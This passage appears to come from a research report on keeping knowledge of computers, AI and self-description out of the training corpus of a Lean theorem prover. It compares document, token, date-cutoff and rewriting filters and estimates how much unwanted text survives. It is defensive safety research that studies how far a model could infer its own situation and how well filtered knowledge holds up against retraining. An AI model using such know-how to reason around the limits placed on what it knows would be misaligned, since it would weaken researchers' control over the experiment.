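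Removing papers by label would still discard a good deal of mathematics. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) presents a collection of 9.2 million theorem statements, most of them from arXiv. Dropping every paper with the machine-learning label would remove 323,831 of these, about 3.5%, which is more than the 285,351 from papers with the mathematical logic label. About half of the 33,522 machine-learning papers have a different main category, and many may contain theorems that have little to do with AI.

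A filter that relied on computer-science labels would also miss most papers in numerical analysis. The field studies approximate calculation, nearly always by computer, yet Contaldi (2026) found that only about a fifth of its papers carry an additional computer-science label.

Older mathematical text should need less filtering. In *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, Hazra, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1.2 million papers in physics, mathematics and computer science and found that citations from mathematics to machine learning were growing exponentially.

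### Mathematics written with AI

The corpus also contains AI-written text, which sometimes carries obvious traces of its origin. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv authors risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Some web pages contain pasted chatbot answers with phrases such as "as an AI language model". These phrases are especially harmful to the experiment because they are first-person statements of descriptive self-knowledge, and a prover that learned to continue such text would learn to describe itself in the same way.

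Most AI-written mathematics probably contains no such phrase, so researchers have to estimate how much there is from writing style. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives estimates of 7.7% for mathematics abstracts and 4.1% for introductions.

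The share has since grown. The detector in *SnapJudge* (2026), designed for text full of formulas, flagged 17.6% of sampled arXiv proofs from August 2026 as AI-generated. Few of these are likely to be false alarms, since it flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The threshold is so strict that the detector probably misses some AI-written proofs. Comparing the 17.6% figure with the word-frequency estimates does not give an exact rate of growth, because the two measure different things and the sample included proofs from computer science and other fields.

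The number of papers has risen at the same time. Contaldi counted 3,945 new mathematics papers without a computer-science label in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. The rise followed the release of AI models that can work for long periods on their own, though submission counts cannot show which papers those models wrote. Contaldi's paper, which is about arXiv rather than mathematics, illustrates the difficulty for a filter. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus 5.5 with the first draft, and deleting that credit would leave the prose Claude drafted.

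The tiers do not determine whether such prose should stay. A correct proof that never mentions AI contains no explicit information about what the prover is, even if an AI wrote the proof. Cautious researchers could discard everything published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they would also lose several years of human mathematics.

### Four passages through the tiers

The following invented passages show how the tiers would work in practice. The first comes from a computer-assisted proof:

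> Lemma 4. Every graph on the list contains a reducible configuration. Proof. By Lemma 3, the list has 1,482 graphs. We checked each one with a C++ program, which ran for nine hours on a laptop.

The AI tier doesn't change this passage. The software tier removes the last sentence, which leaves the lemma without a proof. An editor could keep the words "we checked each one", but that would suggest that people had examined 1,482 graphs by hand. A prover trained on many texts with missing proofs might also learn to assert things without proving them, although Lean would reject the results. Deleting the whole proof and presenting the lemma as a known fact would be better.

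A lemma about computability raises a different problem:

> Lemma. No machine can decide, for every number e, whether machine Mₑ halts on input e. Proof. Suppose a machine D can. Build a machine that halts on input e exactly when D outputs that Mₑ does not. This new machine has some number d. It halts on input d exactly when it does not, a contradiction.

These machines are abstract, so the AI and software tiers keep the lemma, though a keyword filter would probably delete it. The theory-of-computation tier removes all of it. A similar argument in set theory shows that no list S₀, S₁, S₂, … includes every set of natural numbers, because the set of all e that do not belong to Sₑ differs from every set on the list. A filtered prover could still learn the technique from that proof.

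Now consider a comment from Mathlib:

> The kernel of a group homomorphism is a normal subgroup. Do not tag this lemma with `simp`, because the simplifier loops and the build times out.

In Lean, `simp` is a tactic that simplifies a goal using lemmas tagged `simp`. The exemption for Lean keeps the whole comment in the text until the Lean tier, which removes the second sentence. The first sentence is ordinary group theory and worth keeping. A keyword filter that worked sentence by sentence could remove the first and keep the second, because only the first contains the word "kernel".

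The last passage is a chatbot's answer that someone has pasted into a forum:

> Great question! The sum of 1/n² converges, because 1/n² is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n for every n ≥ 2, and those differences add up to 1. As an AI language model I can't draw a graph, but here is some Python code that plots the partial sums.

The AI tier has to remove the chatbot's description of itself. If it cuts only that description, the offer of Python code remains until the software tier removes it. The argument about the sum is correct and mentions no computer, so no tier strictly has to remove it. Deleting the entire answer would still be sensible, because the rest may carry a chatbot's habits of speech and many textbooks contain the same argument.

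### Why some of Lean has to stay

Researchers can remove text about Lean, but they have to keep proofs written in Lean because the prover learns from these examples how to write proofs that Lean accepts. Tactics are programs, so every example proof is code that calls other code.

Some of this material is easy to drop. A prover can do without two Lean tactics that Buzzard mentions, `polyrith`, which sends an algebra question to software on a remote server, and `sagredo`, which queries a language model for help with a proof. Researchers can also strip out comments and hide Lean's error messages, which refer to things like timeouts. NanoProof's search discards tactics that fail, so its network does not need the error messages. A prover that revises its work in response to Lean's messages, as models do in h1, would get far more of this language as input.

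Researchers could also replace Lean's keywords with arbitrary symbols, then translate the prover's output back before checking it. This would hide words such as `import`, but the prover would still learn a rigid notation in which a single wrong symbol can ruin a proof. Buzzard compares formal proof to a game such as chess or Go. People can learn the rules of a game without knowing who enforces them, and a prover could likewise learn to use Lean without knowing that Lean is a program.

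The prover could instead write ordinary mathematical prose, which a separate translator would turn into Lean. But a Lean proof has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, so the translator would do part of the proving. If the translator had learned from unfiltered text, the experiment would no longer test a prover without knowledge of computers and AI.

### What cleaned mathematics still reveals

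Even after perfect filtering, the corpus would contain real-world examples and other signs that people wrote it. People who debate AI safety online disagree about how much a prover could infer from these signs.

Research papers contain subtler clues. Number theorists study how to factor numbers with hundreds of digits partly because encryption depends on how hard this is. A checked list of 1,482 graphs suggests that a machine did the checking. A strong enough prover might infer from thousands of such hints that the authors had fast calculating machines.

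The opposing argument is that these hints concern the authors and their tools. To gain descriptive self-knowledge, the prover would have to infer that some machines learn from text, that people used this text to train one, and that it is that machine. Training may also do little to reward these inferences. A chess program improves by analysing the board, and thinking about the room would not help it win. Formal proof is similar, because Lean's rules completely determine what counts as success.

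The chess comparison suits reinforcement learning on Lean proofs but suits pretraining less well. A model in pretraining has to predict what human authors write next, which is easier if it knows about them and their tools. Pretraining can therefore encourage the model to infer that the authors had calculating machines. It encourages inferences about the reader much less, because the next word in an old proof does not depend on who is reading it.

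There is some evidence that mathematical text contains few explicit clues to its date. To train models with no knowledge of events after a chosen date, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, removed fine-tuning examples that referred to later events. They removed under 0.5% of the examples in each of two mathematics datasets, compared with about 15% in each of two datasets of general instructions. But they were filtering for references to events, whereas the proposed experiment has to account for clues as faint as an unusually long list of cases. Fine-tuning exercises also lack the reference lists and acknowledgements of research papers.

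A strong prover might well deduce from filtered mathematical text that the people who wrote it had computers. Deducing what it is itself looks much harder, but nobody has measured how hard. A prover of NanoProof's size seems unlikely to manage it, but stronger provers might, so researchers cannot assume that a prover lacks self-knowledge just because its training text was filtered.

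## Methods of removal and how much they miss

If the filter misses a page that describes a computer, the prover can learn from that page that computers exist, without having to deduce it. A filter's recall is the share of unwanted text it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless text it removes by mistake. The two tend to rise together, because a filter strict enough to catch every passing mention of a computer will also delete some ordinary mathematics.

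Researchers can delete whole documents, hide single sentences or words, use only text written before computers existed, or rewrite passages. All four methods have working examples, but in subjects such as medicine, weapons and history, so applying them to mathematics involves some guesswork.

### Deleting whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train language models that lacked the knowledge of biology most relevant to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

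1. A language model read 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics and picked out technical terms. After a second round of checks, 6,178 terms remained. Any document that contained at least two of them went on to the next stage, and all other documents stayed in the corpus.
2. A smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, gave each flagged document a score. The filter deleted those that scored above a threshold.

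The first stage, a simple text search, cleared more than 90% of the documents, so filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the word list alone, deleting everything it flagged. On labelled test documents, the list caught about 98% of the unwanted ones. But when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents were unwanted.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted biology, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model filtered with the word list alone scored 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. On a broad test of general knowledge, the filtered model scored 43.2% and the unfiltered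 model 44.9%. Adding the second stage in the last part of training raised the general score to 44.8%.

The filtered models resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. However, filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge, as the models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A filtered prover might likewise use a description of its own situation, so researchers also have to filter the instructions and messages it reads while it works.

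In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. They report this as a 33% relative drop, which means two-thirds of the advantage remained. The effect on mathematics was too noisy to be of much use here, because some filter settings lowered the mathematics score and others raised it.

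Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, did best. But when they used it as a second check on the real corpus, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. To avoid this problem, researchers should test a filter for mathematical text on real papers, textbooks and forum posts, including passages that imply the use of a computer without mentioning one.

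Deleting whole documents works well for machine-learning papers, programming tutorials and pages of chatbot answers, but badly for ordinary mathematics. If a 20,000-token paper on finite groups mentions a computer in one 25-token sentence, deleting the paper removes 799 harmless tokens for every unwanted one. A rule that deletes a document only when it contains two listed terms might keep the whole paper, including that sentence. The list would also have to favour phrases such as "neural network" and "source code" over ambiguous words such as "kernel".

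### Hiding sentences and words

To remove medical ability from language models, Rathi and Radford labeled every token in the corpus as medical or not, then skipped the medical ones in training. The same method would remove only the 25 tokens.

The researchers labelled sample documents by running them through an existing language model and applying a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. They picked out 600 features that concerned medicine and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to process the rest of the corpus. The classifier read the text in both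 directions, since only the context shows whether "virus" means an illness or malicious software. A filter for mathematical text would also need context, for example to tell the kernel of a homomorphism from the kernel of an operating system.

Rathi and Radford compared two ways of hiding the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. The largest model trained with removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.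 Hiding tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Loss masking would be a poor choice for the proposed experiment, because the prover would still read about computers and could learn something about them from context. A placeholder is safer, but if placeholders often follow the words "we verified the remaining cases", the prover might learn that something unnamed does the verifying. Cutting the sentence would leave no placeholder, but could join two steps of a proof that don't belong together.

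The labels can be less detailed than the ones above. When Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, the filters were only slightly worse. Researchers could therefore have a language model mark which sentences in a sample of papers refer to computing, check the labels, and train a classifier on them. Hiding whole sentences also makes sense in mathematics, because hiding only part of a sentence can leave a false statement.

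However, when Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate by removing more text, but the resulting models were worse at everything.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also compared document and token filtering, using models of up to about a billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed about 100,000 after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Token filtering's advantage was therefore about 2.3 to 1, much smaller than 7,000 to 30, although the two studies measured different things. Token filtering also damaged biology more, but it removed more medical knowledge too, so the result doesn't show which method is more selective.

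Both counts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because *Deep Ignorance* used specialised questions, whereas a model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary. Similarly, a prover could learn to imitate the acknowledgements of a computer-assisted paper long before it understood what a computer was.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method goes further than filtering. During pretraining, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text, and it then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up. This method might leave a prover more ignorant than filtering would, but it would spoil the comparison, because training a model to fail on text about computing could also damage its ability in related mathematics. Researchers could not tell that damage from the effect of the missing knowledge.

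### Using only old text

The simplest filter is a cutoff date, since nobody has to find mentions of the electronic computer in text that predates it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier cutoff for TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens covers 1700 to 1913, and almost 98% of it comes from Harvard Library's digitised books.

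Both models learned facts from after their cutoff dates. Library records can give the wrong date, and old books may carry modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect short sequences of words typical of later periods, but it missed some documents. An earlier, smaller version of talkie identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

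Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their books. They also built their own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because an existing one would have included modern words. TypewriterLM still contained information about the foundation of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to periodicals that the catalogue dated by their first issue, so much later volumes were treated as old. Mathematics has many long-running periodicals, such as the *American Journal of Mathematics*, which began in 1878 and is still published.

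In Luo and colleagues' tests, each model showed some knowledge of fewer than 1% of events from after its cutoff, and almost never gave the right year as well. But talkie gave fully correct answers for only 34.5% of the earlier events it could have read about, and TypewriterLM for only 6.2%. If a model forgets most of what it has read, questions of this kind will miss most of the leaks. Outsiders couldn't search talkie's corpus for leaks at its launch either, because the developers hadn't released the corpus. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Levine as promising to try to share the data, or at least the scripts to reproduce it.

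Teaching the models to answer questions risked more leaks, since the usual training examples are modern. Levine and colleagues drew examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this gave it some modern habits, and the smaller version began to answer in lists, like articles on the web. Luo and colleagues were stricter, taking every answer from an old document and using TypewriterLM itself to write most of the questions.

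Talkie also shows how hard it is to measure how much a date cutoff weakens a model. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin, with the same design and amount of compute, on web text. Talkie does worse on average, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models do about equally well on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the gap comes from the choice of subjects in old books and from bad transcriptions of scanned pages. In separate experiments, they found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Formulas are harder to transcribe than prose, so a prover trained on old mathematics might fall behind its modern twin only because of errors in its text.

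Levine and colleagues gave Python exercises to a series of models trained on pre-1931 text, with a few solved examples in the prompt and 100 attempts at each exercise. The models solved some of them, although their training data contained no programs apart from any that had leaked in. One example showed how to encode a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and one of the models, Talkie, wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to an example, and matching models trained on modern text did far better. Still, the result suggests that a model can begin to use a formal notation without training on text about the machines that run it. A prover would have a much easier task, because it would train on hundreds of thousands of steps from Lean proofs instead of relying on a few examples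 in a prompt.

The larger problem is that a 1930 cutoff would remove much mathematics that has nothing to do with computers. Calculus, Euclidean geometry, complex analysis and most of classical number theory would remain, and these cover much of what olympiad problems require. But along with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, and Turing's theory of computation, the cutoff would remove Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms for probability, published in 1933, and category theory, which Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced in 1945. Most of modern algebraic geometry is later still. Even Mathlib's definition of a limit relies on filters, which Henri Cartan introduced in 1937.

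Restricting the corpus to English would make this worse, because much of the leading research of the time appeared in German and French. Emmy Noether's 1921 paper on ideals, a foundation of modern algebra, is in German. A prover with this background would have little chance of solving FATE-X's advanced algebra problems or proving current research conjectures.

A cutoff date also leaves in some discussion of thinking machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace discussed whether Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate anything, and in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* Samuel Butler considered whether machines might become conscious. The Lean proofs would have to be modern in any case. Old text is therefore more useful as a fairly clean addition to a filtered modern corpus than as a replacement for it.

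### Rewriting passages

Modern papers sometimes mention a computer in the same sentence as a fact that the proof needs. For example:

> Using a computer algebra system, we find that the simple group of order 168 has six conjugacy classes.

Suppose a proof says that a computer found six conjugacy classes in the simple group of order 168. If the next step uses the number six, hiding that sentence breaks the argument. A language model could rewrite it as "The simple group of order 168 has six conjugacy classes", which keeps the fact and removes the mention of the computer.

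*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used rewriting followed by a check. The study trained a language model to forecast events, but some of the training questions leaked information about the answers. A model edited the questions to remove the leaks but missed some, so a text search then discarded the questions that still contained one. Training on the original questions made the forecaster worse, while training on the cleaned ones improved it.

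A rewriting model can also add new leaks. Levine and colleagues tried transcribing scanned pages with recent AI systems and found that the systems tended to insert modern facts into old text. A model that rewrites mathematics could do the same, for instance by adding a remark about how one would calculate the answer today.

Changing the details of a passage may not be enough to make it harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, hoping to make their filtered models even harder to retrain. Further training on these papers often raised the models' scores on the unwanted biology instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Similarly, replacing "neural network" with an invented word throughout a page would leave its explanation of how neural networks learn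 intact.

Luo and colleagues' training examples were checked by a program that accepted an answer only if every word came from the original passage or a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", and every number appeared in the original. A similar check would be useful here. For the sentence about the simple group, it would accept the good rewrite and reject a version that changed six to seven or falsely added "by hand". But it would also accept "The group of order 168 has six conjugacy classes", which leaves out the word "simple". That is wrong because there are many groups of this order, and the cyclic one has 168 conjugacy classes. Mathematicians would still have to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

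Rewriting also takes more compute than hiding, since a model has to write new text instead of labelling existing text. It complicates the comparison too, because the filtered prover would learn from AI-edited prose that the unfiltered prover never saw. So researchers should probably use it only where losing a sentence would break a proof.

### How much unwanted text remains

Suppose that the corpus has 10 billion tokens, like NanoProof's pretraining text, and that 10% of it is unwanted. This is close to the share that *Alignment Pretraining* flagged as possible discussion of AI in a general corpus. There are then 1 billion unwanted tokens and 9 billion harmless ones. With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

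unwanted tokens left = 1 billion × (1 − 0.99) = 10 million

harmless tokens lost = 9 billion × 0.05 = 450 million

The filtered corpus has 8.56 billion tokens, about 0.12% of which are unwanted. To give both provers the same amount of training, researchers would have to replace the 1.44 billion tokens removed or repeat some of the remaining text. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a larger pool of documents.

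The next table shows how the result changes with recall when the false-positive rate is held at 5%. In practice, higher recall would probably raise that rate.

| Recall | Unwanted tokens left | Share of the filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 million | 1.2% |
| 98% | 20 million | 0.23% |
| 99% | 10 million | 0.12% |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 0.012% |

Ten million tokens are roughly 7.5 million words, or about 90 books. If a tenth of this text were about AI, the prover would be trained on the equivalent of nine books on the subject.

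In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. A filter with 99% recall left about 7 million Spanish tokens, and the model learned noticeably more Spanish than it did with a perfect filter. Spanish may be unusually easy to learn from a small amount of text, because the same common words keep appearing. Scattered remarks about software would teach less, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that 10 million leftover tokens are too few to matter.

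Shilov and colleagues propose a method that is less affected by text the filter misses. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text that the filter has flagged, only this part changes, and after training the researchers set it to zero. Text that the filter misses also tends to change mainly the reserved part, because that is where the model already handles the subject. In one test, the filter missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the reserved part was set to zero, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

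The method could also produce both provers from a single training run, one before the deletion and one after it. But the filtered prover would have trained on all the unwanted text, so the test would depend on how completely the deletion removed what it had learned from that text. Shilov and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 254 million parameters. For a first experiment, a prover that was never trained on most of the unwanted text provides clearer evidence.

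It is uncertain whether missed text matters more or less in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, while Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. Both could be right, because Rathi and Radford measured how far a filtered model fell behind an unfiltered one. A larger filtered model can fall further behind and still learn more about the filtered subject than a smaller one. Their filtered models continued to improve at medical text as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford also warn that very large models might learn a subject from the few examples that escape the filter. The proposed experiment depends on how much the filtered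 prover learns about the removed subjects, so success with a prover of NanoProof's size would not show that the same filter is good enough for a much larger one.

Adding a second filter may help less than one would expect, because the two filters would probably miss many of the same passages, such as a remark that "the remaining cases took nine hours". If their misses were independent, two filters that each missed 10% of the unwanted text would together miss only 1%. Chen and colleagues found that adding a search for dangerous names to their classifier did not consistently improve results. It also matters how researchers combine the filters. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter deleted a document only if it failed both tests. This saves harmless text, but the whole process can't have a higher recall than the word list's 98%.

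The mistaken deletions won't be spread evenly across mathematics either. Suppose that logic makes up 3% of the harmless text, or 270 million tokens. A filter could mistake all of it for computer science, delete it, and still have a false-positive rate of only 3%. Researchers should measure the rate separately for logic, combinatorics, numerical analysis and other fields close to computing. Mistakes also make up a larger share of deletions when unwanted text is rarer. If only 1% of the corpus were unwanted, as might be true of the AI tier in a collection of pure mathematics, the same filter would remove 99 million unwanted tokens and 495 million harmless ones.

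Researchers can estimate how much unwanted text remains by reading a random sample of what the filter kept. If they read 3,000 passages and found nothing unwanted, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the kept passages were unwanted. In this example, that would mean a recall of slightly over 99%, if the readers noticed every indirect reference.

Researchers should set a stricter removal target for the most harmful text, such as chatbots' descriptions of themselves, than for software citations, from which the prover would learn very little. Chatbots' descriptions often use stock phrases, so a text search can easily remove most of them. Explanations of how language models work vary more in wording, so researchers would have to find them with a classifier and then check its results by hand.

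## Training the prover without teaching it what was removed

A prover pretrained on filtered text can still learn about AI and computers later, because most provers then train on other material, much of it written by AI. A translated problem can include a chatbot's comment, and a proof copied from a stronger model can include that model's remarks about itself. Researchers therefore have to start with a model trained only on the filtered corpus and control all the training data that follows.

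### Why existing models are unsuitable

Most strong open provers begin as general language models. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) started from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to build Reaper-1, which searches for proofs much as AlphaProof does. Training on proofs does not reliably erase what such models already learned about AI. At one stage Lin and colleagues even averaged the trained model's weights (its internal numbers) with the base model's, because training had made its proofs less varied.

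Researchers could try to suppress the unwanted knowledge in a finished model, but O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that retraining would restore suppressed knowledge more easily than knowledge filtered out of the training text. Starting both twins from Qwen3 would also spoil the comparison, because both would have learned from the same unfiltered text.

### NanoProof's recipe, with a filter added

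NanoProof is the best available template because Kripner and Straka trained it from random weights and released the data, code and finished model. A filtered version could follow the same four steps.

1. Choose a tokenizer. NanoProof uses the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with extra tokens for symbols that occur at least 1,000 times in Mathlib. A filtered prover should have its own.
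2. Pretrain on mathematical text. NanoProof's 10 billion tokens came from Nemotron-CC-Math-4+, a collection of web pages. The filter does most of its work here. The full Nemotron-CC-Math collection has about 133 billion tokens, so researchers would have plenty of text to replace what they removed.
3. Fine-tune on Mathlib. A program splits human proofs into small steps, runs them again in Lean and discards the 9.53% of proofs that it can't convert and verify. For the theory-of-computation tier, researchers would also drop proofs that use Mathlib's definitions of Turing machines and computable functions, which a program can find by name.
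4. Search, and learn from the successes. NanoProof attempts theorems from its set of machine-translated statements. A scheduler favours those at the edge of its ability by choosing less often the theorems it has proved several times in a row and those it has never proved. Successful proofs go into a store of training examples, and a tenth of the examples in each update still come from Mathlib.

After step 2, the network reads only proof states and writes only tactics, so all the English prose it trains on comes from the filtered corpus. This makes it much easier to keep text about AI and computers out of its training data than with a prover that reasons in words.

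Between steps 2 and 3, Kripner and Straka also tried training on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, but left it out because it brought no improvement. This is also encouraging, because public code comes with comments about software, and a filtered prover of this size can apparently do without it.

### What the stronger provers' scores show

The table compares NanoProof with three stronger provers. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that drafts lemmas, then revises its proof using Lean's messages and its own summaries.

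| Prover | Starting point | MiniF2F test score | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Random weights | 50.8% | 16 searches |
| Reaper-1 | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 32 searches |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 88.1% | 32 whole proofs |
| Seed-Prover | A large language model | 99.6% | Repeated drafts and revisions |

This gap mostly reflects how much larger the other projects were. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the seven-billion-parameter base model behind BFS-Prover took roughly 2,000 times NanoProof's entire compute. Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 times as many parameters as NanoProof and can write 30,000 tokens per attempt, while NanoProof's tactics are limited to 24 tokens each. Filtering caused none of the gap, because NanoProof's corpus was unfiltered.

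Reaper-1 is a closer match in size and method. Before any reinforcement learning, it solved 62.3% of the problems, 11.5 percentage points more than the finished NanoProof. A larger search budget explains little of the final difference, since Reaper-1 still reached 77% when Wang and colleagues cut each search to NanoProof's limit of 512 simulations (passes through the tree of possible proofs). General pretraining probably helped, but Reaper-1 also had twice as many attempts, extra training on Lean, a separate model to look up useful theorems, and far more reinforcement learning. Qwen3's pretraining would have supplied a lot of mathematics along with any knowledge of AI, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not show which mattered.

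In geometry, a model trained from scratch has nearly matched a pretrained one. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says that AlphaGeometry 2's language model, though based on Gemini, was trained from scratch on synthetic data. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry started from a pretrained language model. On a set of 50 olympiad geometry problems, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 and Seed-Geometry solved 43. In both systems, however, a conventional program derives the consequences of a diagram, and the language model only has to suggest extra points and lines. It would be hard to divide the work this way in most other areas of mathematics.

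High scores on MiniF2F may also overstate a prover's ability. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a prover that solves 93.0% of the test problems, then used a language model to alter the problems. Every prover they tested did worse on the altered set. This may be because the provers had seen some of the originals in training, but some alterations also generalise a problem, which could make it harder. MiniF2F is also a poor guide to performance on advanced problems. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), Goedel-Prover-V2 solved none of the 100 problems in FATE-X, the algebra benchmark on which the leading system now solves 90.

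### How AlphaProof was trained

AlphaProof is better evidence that a prover can become strong without starting as a general chatbot. Its network first trained on 30 times as much code and mathematical text as NanoProof's. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the network then learned to imitate human proofs from Mathlib, using pairs of a proof state and the tactic that came next.

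Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to translate about one million problems into Lean for reinforcement learning. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and trained on those it settled. A mistranslation that makes a true statement false is still useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to disprove it. During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and kept training on them until it found full solutions.

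Translation used more compute than any other stage. Kripner and Straka list 100,000 chip-days for it, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning and 500 for each problem that AlphaProof attempted with the help of variations. NanoProof avoided this stage by using a public set of translations, though the compute used to produce that set is undisclosed.

In this design, Gemini supplied the problem statements, and the proofs came from people and AlphaProof's own search. A filtered AlphaProof could therefore keep most of the later training stages. The pretraining data would be a bigger obstacle because the software tier would remove the code, and nobody knows how much of AlphaProof's strength came from that code.

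### What the tokenizer gives away

A program builds a tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. GPT-2's sample consisted of web pages, so common web words such as "software" became single tokens.

Including a token for "software" in the vocabulary teaches the prover almost nothing, because the prover receives only a number for each token, and that number has no meaning until the word appears in training. Unused tokens cause a more serious problem when researchers test the prover on text about computers. If a word's token never occurred in training, the prover has not learned a useful internal representation of it. The prover would then assign the text a lower probability partly because of the unused token, so the test would underestimate its knowledge.

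Training a new tokenizer on the filtered corpus, as Luo and colleagues did with their old books, would avoid this, because unfamiliar words would break into fragments that the prover had learned from other words. This takes very little compute, but both twins should use the same tokenizer. The unfiltered twin would then need more tokens to read the same passage about software, which could put it at a slight disadvantage.

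### Problems translated by AI

A machine-translated problem can carry more than mathematics. Here is an invented example, with the proof left out:

```lean
-- The chatbot answers b questions an hour.
theorem chatbot_rate (b : ℝ) (hchatbot : 3 * b + 4 = 19) : b = 5 := by
```

A prover like NanoProof sees only the proof state:

```lean
b : ℝ
hchatbot : 3 * b + 4 = 19
⊢ b = 5
```

The comment and the theorem's name are gone, but the hypothesis is still called `hchatbot`. When NanoProof reuses its own proofs for training, a program randomly renames some of the hypotheses and shuffles their order. A filtered version could rename all of them before they reach the network, during both search and training, so that the equation gives no sign of who wrote it. The network would lose some useful hints, such as a name that marks a number as positive.

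Because this treatment takes few resources, researchers should probably accept machine-translated statements. Stricter researchers could avoid AI translators by using statements that people wrote in Lean or by extracting new ones from the prover's failed proofs, but they would have fewer problems to train on. Lean's `extract_goal` command turns an unfinished part of a proof into a separate statement. Lin and colleagues used it to create easier exercises from failed proofs, and added the negation of each one because some of the extracted statements were false. This method needs no outside writer, but the exercises stay close to problems the prover already has.

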